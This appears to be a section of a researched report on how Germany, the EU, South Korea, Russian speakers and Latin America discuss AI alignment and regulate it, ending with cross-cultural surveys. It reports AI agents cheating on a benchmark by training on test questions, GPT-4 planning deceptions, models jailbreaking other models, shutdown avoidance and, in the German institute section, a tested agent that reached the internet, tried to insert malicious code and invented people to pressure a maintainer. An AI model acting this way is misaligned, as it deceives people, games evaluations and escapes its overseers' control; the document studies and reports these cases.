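The fullest German statement on AI and human nature came from the German Ethics Council, an advisory body whose 26 members cover fields from medicine and law to theology, according to DRZE's *German Ethics Council*. In 2020, the president of the Bundestag had asked it to examine relations between people and machines. One member was Armin Grunwald, who directed both ITAS and TAB for many years. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023), he explains that the Council derives its rules for AI from the view that people act consciously, intentionally and freely.

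The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) starts from the difference between intelligence and reason. The Council lists eight abilities that a person with practical reason has, including understanding moral terms, feeling empathy, weighing conflicting values, justifying a judgement and having enough self-control to act on it. It argues that these abilities depend on one another, on a living body and on growing up in a culture. AI systems can imitate some of them, but the Council holds that existing systems lack judgement, intentions and any reference to a reality beyond language.

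The Council defines action narrowly, as purposeful, intentional and controlled behaviour. Machines therefore do not act, even when they carry out complex operations that change the world. Because they cannot act, they cannot bear responsibility, which stays with the people who build, sell and use them. The Council also sees no reason to treat machines as persons now or in the foreseeable future.

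Some philosophers reply that a machine which behaves exactly like a thinking person is thinking. The Council counters with John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. In the Council's version, the people who wrote the instructions know Chinese. That version fits older, hand-written programs better than chatbots. The Council says that even experts with full access to the code cannot fully understand the strategies an algorithm develops in training, so for a chatbot there may be nobody who wrote the instructions and understands them.

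The Council then asks whether a use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's ability to be the origin of what they do. Software that finds tumours early expands authorship by giving patients more treatments to choose from, but diminishes it if doctors forget how to read a scan. In psychotherapy, the Council found that apps had sometimes replaced the therapist almost completely. Its chair, Alena Buyx, said in the Council's 2023 press release that "AI must not be used to replace people." The opinion is less strict, since the Council also says there that hospitals must offer an AI application to all relevant patients once careful studies show it works better than conventional treatment.

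### Digital humanism

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former federal culture minister, was the Council's deputy chair at the time. In *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), he and the film scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld had already criticized both treating machines as people and treating people as machines. A group of mostly computer scientists in Vienna used the same name, digital humanism, for a manifesto in 2019.

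Nida-Rümelin's most relevant point for alignment is that ethics is not optimisation. In the film *I, Robot*, which the book discusses, a robot maximises expected survival by rescuing a man from drowning and leaving a girl with worse odds to die. The man thinks any decent person would have tried to save the girl. German law sets a similar limit on optimisation. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects and violating their dignity. The 2019 report of the government's Data Ethics Commission likewise drew on the constitution's understanding of human nature for the principle that technology should serve people.

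This is a serious objection to any method that turns every human value into a score, and Wang Huanchao makes a related one in China. The objection does not rule out alignment, because engineers can write a prohibition as a fixed limit instead of a penalty that other benefits may outweigh, though they still have to make sure the system obeys it.

Nida-Rümelin also argues that human reason cannot be an algorithm, citing the logician Alonzo Church's proof that no algorithm can decide the validity of every formula in a standard logical language. The argument is weak because nobody has shown that people can do this either.

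### If machines are not agents

An AI system's lack of intentions does not make it easier to switch off. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to, because the survivors multiply. Training similarly strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may include avoiding shutdown if that helps a system finish its tasks. Bostrom's argument applies to any system that steers reliably towards some result, even if it does not want that result in the Council's sense.

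The Council could accept this and call an escaped system a dangerous malfunction, as Bengio and colleagues do. Its position would still mean that a company could not excuse itself by saying that its agent had made the decision. Yamakawa's proposed treaty between people and AIs would also make no sense under this position, because something that has no reasons for what it does cannot promise anything.

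Officials who hear that machines have no intentions might wrongly infer that machines cannot deceive a tester, and so might not check for deception.

The Council does describe a gradual loss of control that can occur even when the software works as intended. People tend to trust automated results more readily than human ones. A welfare official may at first treat the software's recommendations as advice but eventually approve all of them, so that the software in effect makes the decisions, although under the rules it only assists. Bengio and colleagues discuss such risks to human autonomy separately from loss of control. But the first could lead to the second, because people who have stopped checking an AI system's work are unlikely to notice if it begins to hide something.

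### Metzinger's two objections

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind in Mainz, worries about what people might do to machines. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He thinks a system could suffer if it met four conditions:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a model of itself.
- Some of its states are bad from its own point of view.
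- It cannot recognise that its model of itself is only a model, so it experiences those states as its own.

A computer might meet the conditions for suffering without a living body. Since software is easy to copy, one mistake could cause an enormous amount of suffering.

The Ethics Council's emphasis on the body counts against machine consciousness, but that position is philosophical and untested. Metzinger argues that people should not risk creating conscious systems while there is no accepted theory of which systems are conscious. The lack of a theory also makes his proposed moratorium hard to apply, because a regulator could not tell which laboratories were taking the risk.

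His other objection concerns European policy. Metzinger was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. He and another member, from the online retailer Zalando, had to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included autonomous lethal weapons, scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. In an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, Metzinger wrote that the chair asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable" and that industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

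Metzinger called the result "ethics washing" and noted that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He also dismissed "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Yet he thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced. His account is one participant's version, but the change of wording is publicly documented. A German philosopher was therefore trying to get uncontrollable AI onto a European list of prohibitions six years before CeSIA launched its campaign for red lines.

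### From guidelines to law

The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They mention superintelligence and artificial consciousness only in a footnote, which adds that many people consider such concerns unrealistic.

The European Commission turned much of this into its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The rules are stricter for riskier uses, an approach the Data Ethics Commission had also recommended, with five levels of risk. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow a person to intervene. The person supervising the system must also be able to recognise the tendency to trust it too much, which worried the Ethics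 Council. Environmental goals remained mostly voluntary.

The EU AI Act bans social scoring, which was one of Metzinger's red lines. It exempts military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. It also does not ban AI that people can't control.

The EU AI Act addresses loss of control through its chapter on general-purpose models. The original proposal dealt with uses of AI and had no such chapter. Parliament and the Council of the EU added it after ChatGPT appeared, despite a 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation. The Act mentions alignment with human intent in an explanatory recital. Its binding articles require companies with the most capable models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

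The code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 is much more explicit, naming loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model, and explain their conclusion in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

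The company sets its own threshold, so even a reckless company could follow the procedure. Signing the code is also voluntary. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models.

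In 2026 the EU also postponed parts of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans that the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
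| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have safety rules |

The two standards bodies responsible for the high-risk rules missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers these rules too demanding and complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of changing them.

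Because of the delay, the rules based most directly on the trustworthy AI guidelines will not fully apply until 2028. But the duties that cover loss of control, which the guidelines mentioned only in a footnote, already apply.

### Safety research in Tübingen, Stuttgart, Munich and Berlin

German researchers rank these risks differently. Commenting on an early edition of the International AI Safety Report, Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), said he saw the greatest danger in faulty systems that gradually influence society. The statement, carried by the science news service idw, described loss of control as controversial. A younger group works directly on loss of control.

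Part of that group is in Tübingen, at an institute with funding from a German foundation and the state of Baden-Württemberg. Maksym Andriushchenko, who works there, led a chapter of the report by Bengio and colleagues, and his colleague Bernhard Schölkopf was a senior adviser. In a test called PostTrainBench, Andriushchenko and others gave AI agents ten hours and one powerful processor to improve a small, untrained chatbot. The best agent's chatbots scored 23 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent for versions trained by professional developers. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. The scores date from around the beginning of 2026 and are probably far too low for current agents. The cheating is the more lasting result, because it is a small, well-documented case of systems pursuing a score instead of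 the task.

Thilo Hagendorff at the University of Stuttgart tested whether language models can deceive. In one scenario, the model plays someone who does not want a burglar to steal an expensive object. The burglar asks which of two rooms the object is in. GPT-4 named the wrong room in 99 per cent of such simple cases. In a harder version, the burglar expects a lie and will do the opposite of what the model says, so the model has to name the correct room to mislead him. GPT-4 managed this in 71 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step first. Earlier models mostly failed.

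The experiment, published in 2024, shows that models can plan a deception. It is weak evidence about whether they deceive people of their own accord, because the scenario supplied the motive. Hagendorff measured only behaviour and did not claim that GPT-4 had intentions, so his result is compatible with the Ethics Council's philosophy. But that philosophy would do little to help someone a model deceives, such as the burglar in the scenario.

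Hagendorff later worked with two colleagues in Spain to test whether four reasoning models could persuade nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests. For 97 per cent of the requests, at least one attacking model succeeded with at least one target. The attacking models needed no human help after the first instruction, so this kind of attack no longer takes much skill.

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper from Munich for a leading machine-learning conference, accuses alignment researchers of "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". It points out that the definition of alignment used by Ji and colleagues does not say whose intentions and values count. A method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

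Ball and Hackemann compare the methods by how hard they are to misuse and how deeply they change the model. Filtering the training data takes enormous resources, but the model then never learns the unwanted facts. Further training with human ratings or written principles takes fewer resources and has a lasting effect, though others can sometimes undo it. Hidden instructions and filters on a running chatbot are easy to change but superficial. Filtering training data can also affect models built elsewhere. Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped the text available for training.

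Their examples include China's rules for chatbots, pressure from the Trump administration on American companies, and Elon Musk's changes to the political answers of his chatbot, Grok. They recommend competition among models, better audits and public education, not an end to alignment research. Their definition of misuse is rather broad, since it includes serving the interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users, and critics could say that of many commercial decisions. But the central point is sound, and it applies to the Moonshot engineers who filtered out hacking material as much as to a censor. Alignment researchers themselves therefore also face the German question about authorship, namely who decides what the machine will say.

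The KIRA Center, a small non-profit company in Berlin, concentrates on policy. Philip Fox, who works there, was a core writer of the 2026 safety report, and Daniel Privitera advised the report's chair. In March 2025, KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, called for an independent scientific institute that would study AI threats to national security but not regulate. The government agreed to create one fifteen months later.

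### Who tests frontier models

Until 2026 no German body had the job of testing frontier models for the state. The closest was the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity agency. Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, counts about 30 staff at its Saarbrücken office, which has two AI units.

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute, more than two years after Germany endorsed the idea at the Seoul summit. According to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), the subject had gained attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack German banks. Die Zeit reported in *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that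 the institute would also review the laws for emergencies.

On 31 August the government announced that the institute would begin in Berlin. heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) quotes its motto as "KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben" (AI must remain controllable). For now it consists of staff from two agencies. The BSI handles security and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, handles safety; German uses the word *Sicherheit* for both. According to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), they are examining leading models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for loss of control.

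Germany now has a state body that examines frontier models, but it is at a very early stage. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, name no model that the institute has tested, and expect Germany to depend heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share until it has built up its own institute. The long-term budget, legal form and location are still undecided. Budget proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the British institute's budget.

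People also disagree about the institute's purpose. According to Wählisch, Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological independence, while DFKI researchers want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in hospitals, workplaces and policing. Pralle and colleagues report proposals for a compromise that would cover weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but not ethics. Bitkom's narrower scope would spare its members questions about discrimination from another authority. It also has a practical advantage, because a new institute with few experts could easily take on more topics than they can handle.

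Pralle and colleagues see a further problem in the choice of agencies. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) also coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany. A company that shows the institute an unreleased model might fear that the regulator will use what it learns to request action from the Commission. Pralle and colleagues suggest sharing only general findings with the two agencies, not confidential details about particular developers.

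Wählisch worries about the opposite danger, that nobody will act on the findings. He also warns that the tests need supervision. In July 2026 an agent that the British institute was testing got onto the live internet, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it. If the German institute finds a model that behaves like this, it can warn ministers, but it cannot make the company delay the release.

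## South Korea, the Russian-speaking world and Latin America

South Korea's parliament included the country's AI safety institute in a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, whereas Germany has yet to settle the legal form of its institute. In Russia, volunteers were writing about dangerous AI in the 2000s without state support. In Latin America, several AI safety groups started or revived after a course was brought over from France. The evidence is much better for South Korea than for the other two regions, and a few groups in Moscow or São Paulo do not represent all Russian or Portuguese speakers.

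| English | Korean | Russian | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alignment | 정렬 (jeongnyeol) | выравнивание (vyravnivanie), sometimes согласование (soglasovanie) | alineación or alineamiento | alinhamento |
| safety | 안전 (anjeon) | безопасность (bezopasnost) | seguridad | segurança |
| security | 보안 (boan) | безопасность | seguridad | segurança |

### South Korea: alignment as a branch of ethics

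Koreans use 정렬, "alignment", for pupils lining up in a playground and for sorting a spreadsheet. They can add 오 ("wrong") to make 오정렬, "misalignment". Participants at the 2023 Tokyo conference felt the lack of a similar word in Japanese.

Six researchers at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state body, surveyed the field in *인공지능 윤리 기반 정렬 기술 동향* ("Trends in AI Ethics-Based Alignment Technology") (김, 이 and colleagues, 2025). They present alignment as one technical way to build ethical AI. Ethics supplies principles such as fairness and transparency, and engineers use alignment to get a model to follow them. The English-language dispute between ethics and safety has little place in this view.

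김 and colleagues' main Korean example is Iruda, a chatbot that officially launched in December 2020. Its makers withdrew it within a month, after a scandal over sexual harassment, hate speech and the misuse of personal data. 김 and colleagues call this the turning point at which Koreans saw that AI ethics was a practical problem. Their survey starts from social judiciousness but also covers takeover avoidance. It discusses models that seek power, avoid shutdown or hide bad behaviour during training, and it cites the 2023 extinction statement.

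In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, a paper from Sungkyunkwan University and partners abroad, Choi, Lee and colleagues tested language models trained to hold a particular person's values. These models were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without that training, because some values are associated with harmful information. The result matters for the question of whose values count, since it suggests that giving every user a model that shares their own values could make harmful behaviour more likely.

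### What the Korean law covers

South Korea hosted the second international AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024 and opened its own AI safety institute later that year. On 26 December the National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. A subcommittee had merged about 20 bills into one the month before, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the American privacy think tank FPF.

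The law doesn't use the European term "high-risk". It speaks of "high-impact" AI (고영향), meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that someone uses in a listed area. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives these areas:

- energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport
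- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis, such as face recognition, for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions about individuals' rights and duties, such as hiring and loans
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of children in nurseries and schools

The government can add other areas by decree. Companies that offer high-impact AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as the technology allows, protect users, keep records and have people supervise it. Unlike the EU, South Korea bans no uses outright. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), a small sum for a large company, and the science ministry is generally not imposing fines for at least the first year.

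The high-impact category depends on how a model is used, not on what it can do. A chatbot that deceives its testers is not high-impact unless it is used for something like sorting job applicants. A separate article requires the makers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance for American exporters, lists the criteria for these models, which include more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on basic rights. The training threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the law addresses loss of control at all, it does so in this article, though the last criterion is again about rights.

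Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads the safety institute, criticised such thresholds at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. He argued that officials use computing power because it is easy to measure, but that it is a poor measure of danger. A small specialised model can do serious harm, and an ordinary model becomes riskier when someone gives it tools. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) records his alternative, which would combine computing power with a model's proven abilities, autonomy and tools, how many people use it and how sensitive the field is. The proposal is sensible but would be harder to enforce, because a company knows how much computing power it used but may honestly disagree with officials about how autonomous its product is.

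Kim also said that the law defines safety as protecting people from the dangers of AI and maintaining their trust in a society that uses it. His institute's work fits that definition. In a six-month joint study, the institute and Singapore used separate test systems to check whether AI agents leak data in twelve scenarios. Both found that an agent can complete its task perfectly while leaking sensitive information.

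Nearly 200 people came to the workshop, but this is weak evidence of Korean demand for alignment research, because FAR.AI, an American non-profit, organised it alongside a large machine-learning conference that happened to be in Seoul. There was some Korean involvement, though, as Kimin Lee of KAIST, a leading Korean science university, helped choose the programme.

### Who wrote it, and who is rewriting it

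Researchers seem to have had a modest role in the original law and a larger one in its revision. Jang Yeo-kyung, a director of a Korean institute for digital rights, says the science ministry and industry rushed the law through without enough discussion with rights experts or civil society. In an interview with 김 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The Rights of the Affected"), Jang objects most to the exemption for hospitals and companies that only use AI. Jang wants the law to give rights to people affected by AI they neither built nor bought, such as a patient whose doctor relies on a cancer-detection program.

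When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, however, it said that the text reflected the views of industry, civic groups and experts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The National Human Rights Commission still asked for changes a month later.

In March 2026, two months after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, the ministry set up a group of 50 people to improve it, with separate divisions for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. Some members have been drafting amendments since September. If the divisions disagree sharply on an article of the law, they may submit two versions of it, as 이 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*. The group clearly includes legal scholars, but it is less clear whether it includes anyone who studies deceptive models.

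The drafters still have to settle whom the law covers and how people should oversee AI agents. At a Seoul seminar that 김 (2026) covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to judge loan applications. The law applies to companies that "provide" AI. The bank could say that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang said the wording allows this reading, but did not claim that the reading is correct. Jeong Jun-hwa, a parliamentary researcher, said that checking an agent's work afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, but that having a person approve every step might save little work. Jeong wants rules on which actions need approval first, and an assessment of any new rule's costs before parliament adopts it.

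South Korean members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, which is closer to Western ideas of frontier risk than anything in the present law. Another would require companies to limit an AI agent's permissions in advance. A third would classify AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact.

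The government's larger ambition is economic. The national action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (February 2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. None of its twelve strategic areas has "safety" in its title.

### Russian: extinction first, institutions later

Russian has two rival terms for "alignment". Builders use the first, "выравнивание", for levelling a floor. The second, "согласование", means bringing things into agreement, and Russians know it from grammar lessons and from offices, where it refers to circulating a document for everyone's approval. It suggests negotiation, which "выравнивание" does not.

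The Russian Transhumanist Movement, whose members hoped to overcome ageing and death through technology, formed in the early 2000s. Alexey Turchin, a Moscow writer in this circle, translated essays by Bostrom and Yudkowsky and wrote a Russian book on how humanity might die out, *Структура глобальной катастрофы* ("The Structure of the Global Catastrophe"). Years before *Superintelligence* appeared, Russian readers could therefore read the argument that AI might wipe out humanity, presented alongside other possible catastrophes such as asteroids and engineered viruses.

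Turchin later also listed the risks of AI. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sort them by how advanced the AI is. Before a system can improve itself, the main danger may be people who use it as a weapon. While it is improving itself, it might escape from its makers. A system that has already taken over might pursue a wrong goal, or one that is almost right. They conclude that no single safety method is enough, because each stage needs its own.

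This long list of scenarios is a useful corrective to debates that consider only the paperclip machine. But a government can't use it to decide where to start without an estimate of how likely each scenario is.

Other volunteers ran lesswrong.ru, which published Russian translations from the rationalist forum. In 2018, admirers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he wrote to teach his ideas about reasoning, raised more than 11 million roubles to print it in Russian. The campaign shows that rationalist writing has a large Russian readership, though most of the people who paid for the printing probably had no plans to work on AI safety.

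Little is documented about the Russian-speaking community after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Translation continued for at least a while, since the site carries a Russian version of "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (*Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ*), a 2023 survey by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. This doesn't show that the community stayed in Russia, because volunteers could have translated it from abroad. Many educated Russians emigrated, probably including some of these volunteers. Russian law also lets prosecutors declare a foreign organisation "undesirable" and punish people who work with it, which makes it risky to accept the kind of foreign grant that supports groups in Paris.

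Ivan Snetkov, who teaches at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, starts from existential risk and asks which values a machine should have. Снетков (2025), in *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта* ("Metaethical Foundations of AI Alignment"), argues that the two best-known answers in English are inadequate. Russell proposes that a machine learn from what people do, but Snetkov considers behaviour a poor guide to the thinking behind it. Yudkowsky proposes that the machine follow what humanity would want on reflection. Snetkov objects that reflection is a way for one person to sort out their own beliefs, and that applying it to all of humanity may produce a result many individuals reject. He also argues that developers can't avoid the question by calling the machine neutral, because choosing neutrality is itself a moral choice.

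He also describes a "metaproblem", which is that people expect different moral conduct from a machine than from a person, so copying human values into a machine may not give them what they want. He proposes gathering better evidence about morality, either by studying people's moral intuitions experimentally or by looking for moral facts in brain research. The second option is doubtful, since a brain scan can show how someone reached a judgement but not whether the judgement was right.

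Snetkov's account of advanced AI also has a gap. He argues that a "strong" AI would have moral values because it would set its own final goals, and final goals rest on moral values. But the paperclip machine he describes in a footnote has a final goal and no morality.

Not all of his colleagues share his starting point. HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising* reports on a philosophy seminar whose participants worried less about an uprising than about badly trained systems in important jobs and people using AI to control other people's lives. One article and one seminar do not amount to a research field, but the Russian discussion evidently has the same split as the English one.

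### Latin America: an imported course and a local argument

As in French, translating "alignment" was no obstacle in Spanish or Portuguese. The Spanish word, "alineación", is also used for a football team's line-up, and the Portuguese word, "alinhamento", is also used in Brazil for wheel alignment.

In July 2024 Brazil hosted an ML4Good bootcamp, an AI safety course that CeSIA's founders had developed in France. Their local partner was the Condor Initiative, which works with Latin American students. CeSIA says the camp "created and reactivated" four groups and mentions Argentina, Colombia, Rio de Janeiro and the University of São Paulo. "Reactivated" means that people had organised before and then stopped. The organisers published this within months of the camp, too early to know whether the groups would last or produce any research.

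In the same month Brazil's government presented its own AI plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the Good of All"), with a proposed budget of 23 billion reais. It called for Portuguese language models trained on Brazilian data, so that the country would depend less on foreign ones. The year before, ministers and officials from across the region had signed the *Declaración de Santiago*, which calls for ethical AI that respects Latin America's cultural diversity and for a stronger regional voice in international debates. A general AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 classifies software that hires people, assigns their tasks or monitors their performance as high-risk. In 2026 Korean legislators were still proposing to classify some of these uses as high-risk.

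*Microtrabalho no Brasil* (2023), by Matheus Viana Braz, Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli, describes Brazilians who label images, transcribe speech and do other small tasks for AI companies, mostly through foreign platforms that pay by the task. This labour matters for alignment because training on human feedback needs similar workers to compare a chatbot's answers. These workers follow the company's instructions about which answer is better, so Brazilians may supply the feedback without having any say in the values it conveys.

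Critics concerned mainly with dependence on foreign AI have a good practical case for their priorities. A government whose country trains no frontier models has little power over how a Californian laboratory tests them, but it can regulate employers and decide what its own ministries buy. Solving the alignment problem would also do little to reduce this dependence, since an American company would still control a perfectly obedient American model.

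A model that Brazil trains at home could deceive its testers as well as a foreign one could, and Brazilians would suffer from an AI catastrophe wherever it began. People who have taken the bootcamp could help, because a ministry that wants to check a model before buying it needs staff who know how to do it.

Concern about dependence also varies across Latin America. In Argentina, where one of the four groups is based, President Javier Milei has tried to attract American technology companies by promising them light regulation.

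## How large the differences are, and what explains them

The researchers, campaigners and officials who write about alignment are a small, vocal minority in each country. Surveys also cover ordinary AI researchers and the public, and the results do not support the common view that the West is anxious about AI and the East is relaxed about it.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected this 11 years sooner than everyone else. Their median probability that AI would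 cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers educated in Europe or North America.

The difference in estimated risk depends on how the question is worded. Another question asked participants to give probabilities for five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent in every region. Asian-educated researchers gave the best outcome a probability of 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among the others. Asian-educated researchers seem to expect larger effects from AI, but are not necessarily more worried about it.

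Region also affected forecasts less than the wording of the question did. Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the probability of human-level AI by a given year, and others for the year in which the probability would reach a given level. The first version produced a forecast of 34 years and the second a forecast of 17. The overall forecast date had also moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey, fourteen months before.

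Where someone took a first degree is a poor guide to where they work. In the sample of AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 49.3 per cent were originally from Asia but only 18.1 per cent lived there. Grace and colleagues count a Tsinghua graduate who works in Seattle as Asian in their comparison, and they combine China, Japan, India and South Korea under "Asia". Their survey therefore provides little evidence about opinion in Beijing or Tokyo.

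*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had already found the difference in timing, with Asian respondents expecting human-level AI much sooner than North Americans did. That survey is now out of date, and the 2023 one is becoming so. Participants in the 2023 survey expected AI to take about twenty years longer to produce publishable theorems than to write a bestselling novel, but AI systems already prove such theorems.

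Newer studies include too few people outside the West to replace it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They report scepticism in China, Germany and Britain about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They also report a description of Chinese companies as "application oriented". They rightly call this regional evidence speculative, since the employers and universities they name are nearly all American.

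*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe and only 17 people were in Asia, too few to distinguish a Chinese view from a Japanese one.

### What students and the public expect

Public opinion fits the stereotype better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines surveys from more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

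Elite students in China are optimistic too. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent took the opposite view. These results are not directly comparable with the OpinionWay poll, in which three-quarters of French respondents feared losing control of some AI systems, because the questions were different and a person could easily say yes to both.

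Corvino and Li translated many of their questions from Western surveys to compare the answers. A reader of the forum version of *Survey* still questioned how comparable the answers were. Published polls on AI are also rare in China, as Corvino and Li note in another version, so it is hard to check whether other people there share these students' views.

*Perceived (Mis)alignment in generative Artificial Intelligence Varies Across Cultures* has a stronger design. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. They surveyed representative samples totaling 6,362 people in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Germany, the United States and Britain, and measured how far generative AI fell short of the outcomes people wanted.

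The shortfall was large, with an average gap slightly bigger than one standard deviation (*d* = 1.061). People in the Western countries perceived more misalignment, while those in the Eastern countries were more optimistic and trusting. Country accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial η² = 0.132).

The abstract also attributes more than 64 per cent of variance to country, without specifying which variance. The two figures must measure different things, and the smaller one is the standard measure. If it is right, people in the same country still disagree with one another a great deal.

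The researchers found that familiarity with generative AI did not explain the differences, and concluded that culture probably did. That conclusion goes too far, because Germany and Indonesia also differ in wages, age, news coverage and trust in government, and a comparison of six countries cannot easily separate these from culture. The researchers also use "misalignment" to mean disappointment with today's products, so an Indonesian's satisfaction with a chatbot does not show whether they think a future system might resist being switched off. The study did not include China, Japan or France.

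### Four possible causes

Four explanations for the differences between research communities are common. They can all be partly true, but each leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Culture | People from one culture lean the same way, whatever their job |
| Language and access to the English debate | People become more concerned as they learn the arguments |
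| Funding and institutions | Views and research topics follow employers and donors |
| Political limits on speech | Differences appear mainly on subjects that a government restricts |

### Culture

The most direct evidence for culture as an explanation comes from *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The study starts from a psychological theory that people with an "independent" view of themselves feel separate from their surroundings and want to act on them, while people with an "interdependent" view feel part of their surroundings and accept being influenced by them. Ge and colleagues predicted that people with an independent view would want to control AI and those with an interdependent view would want to feel connected to it.

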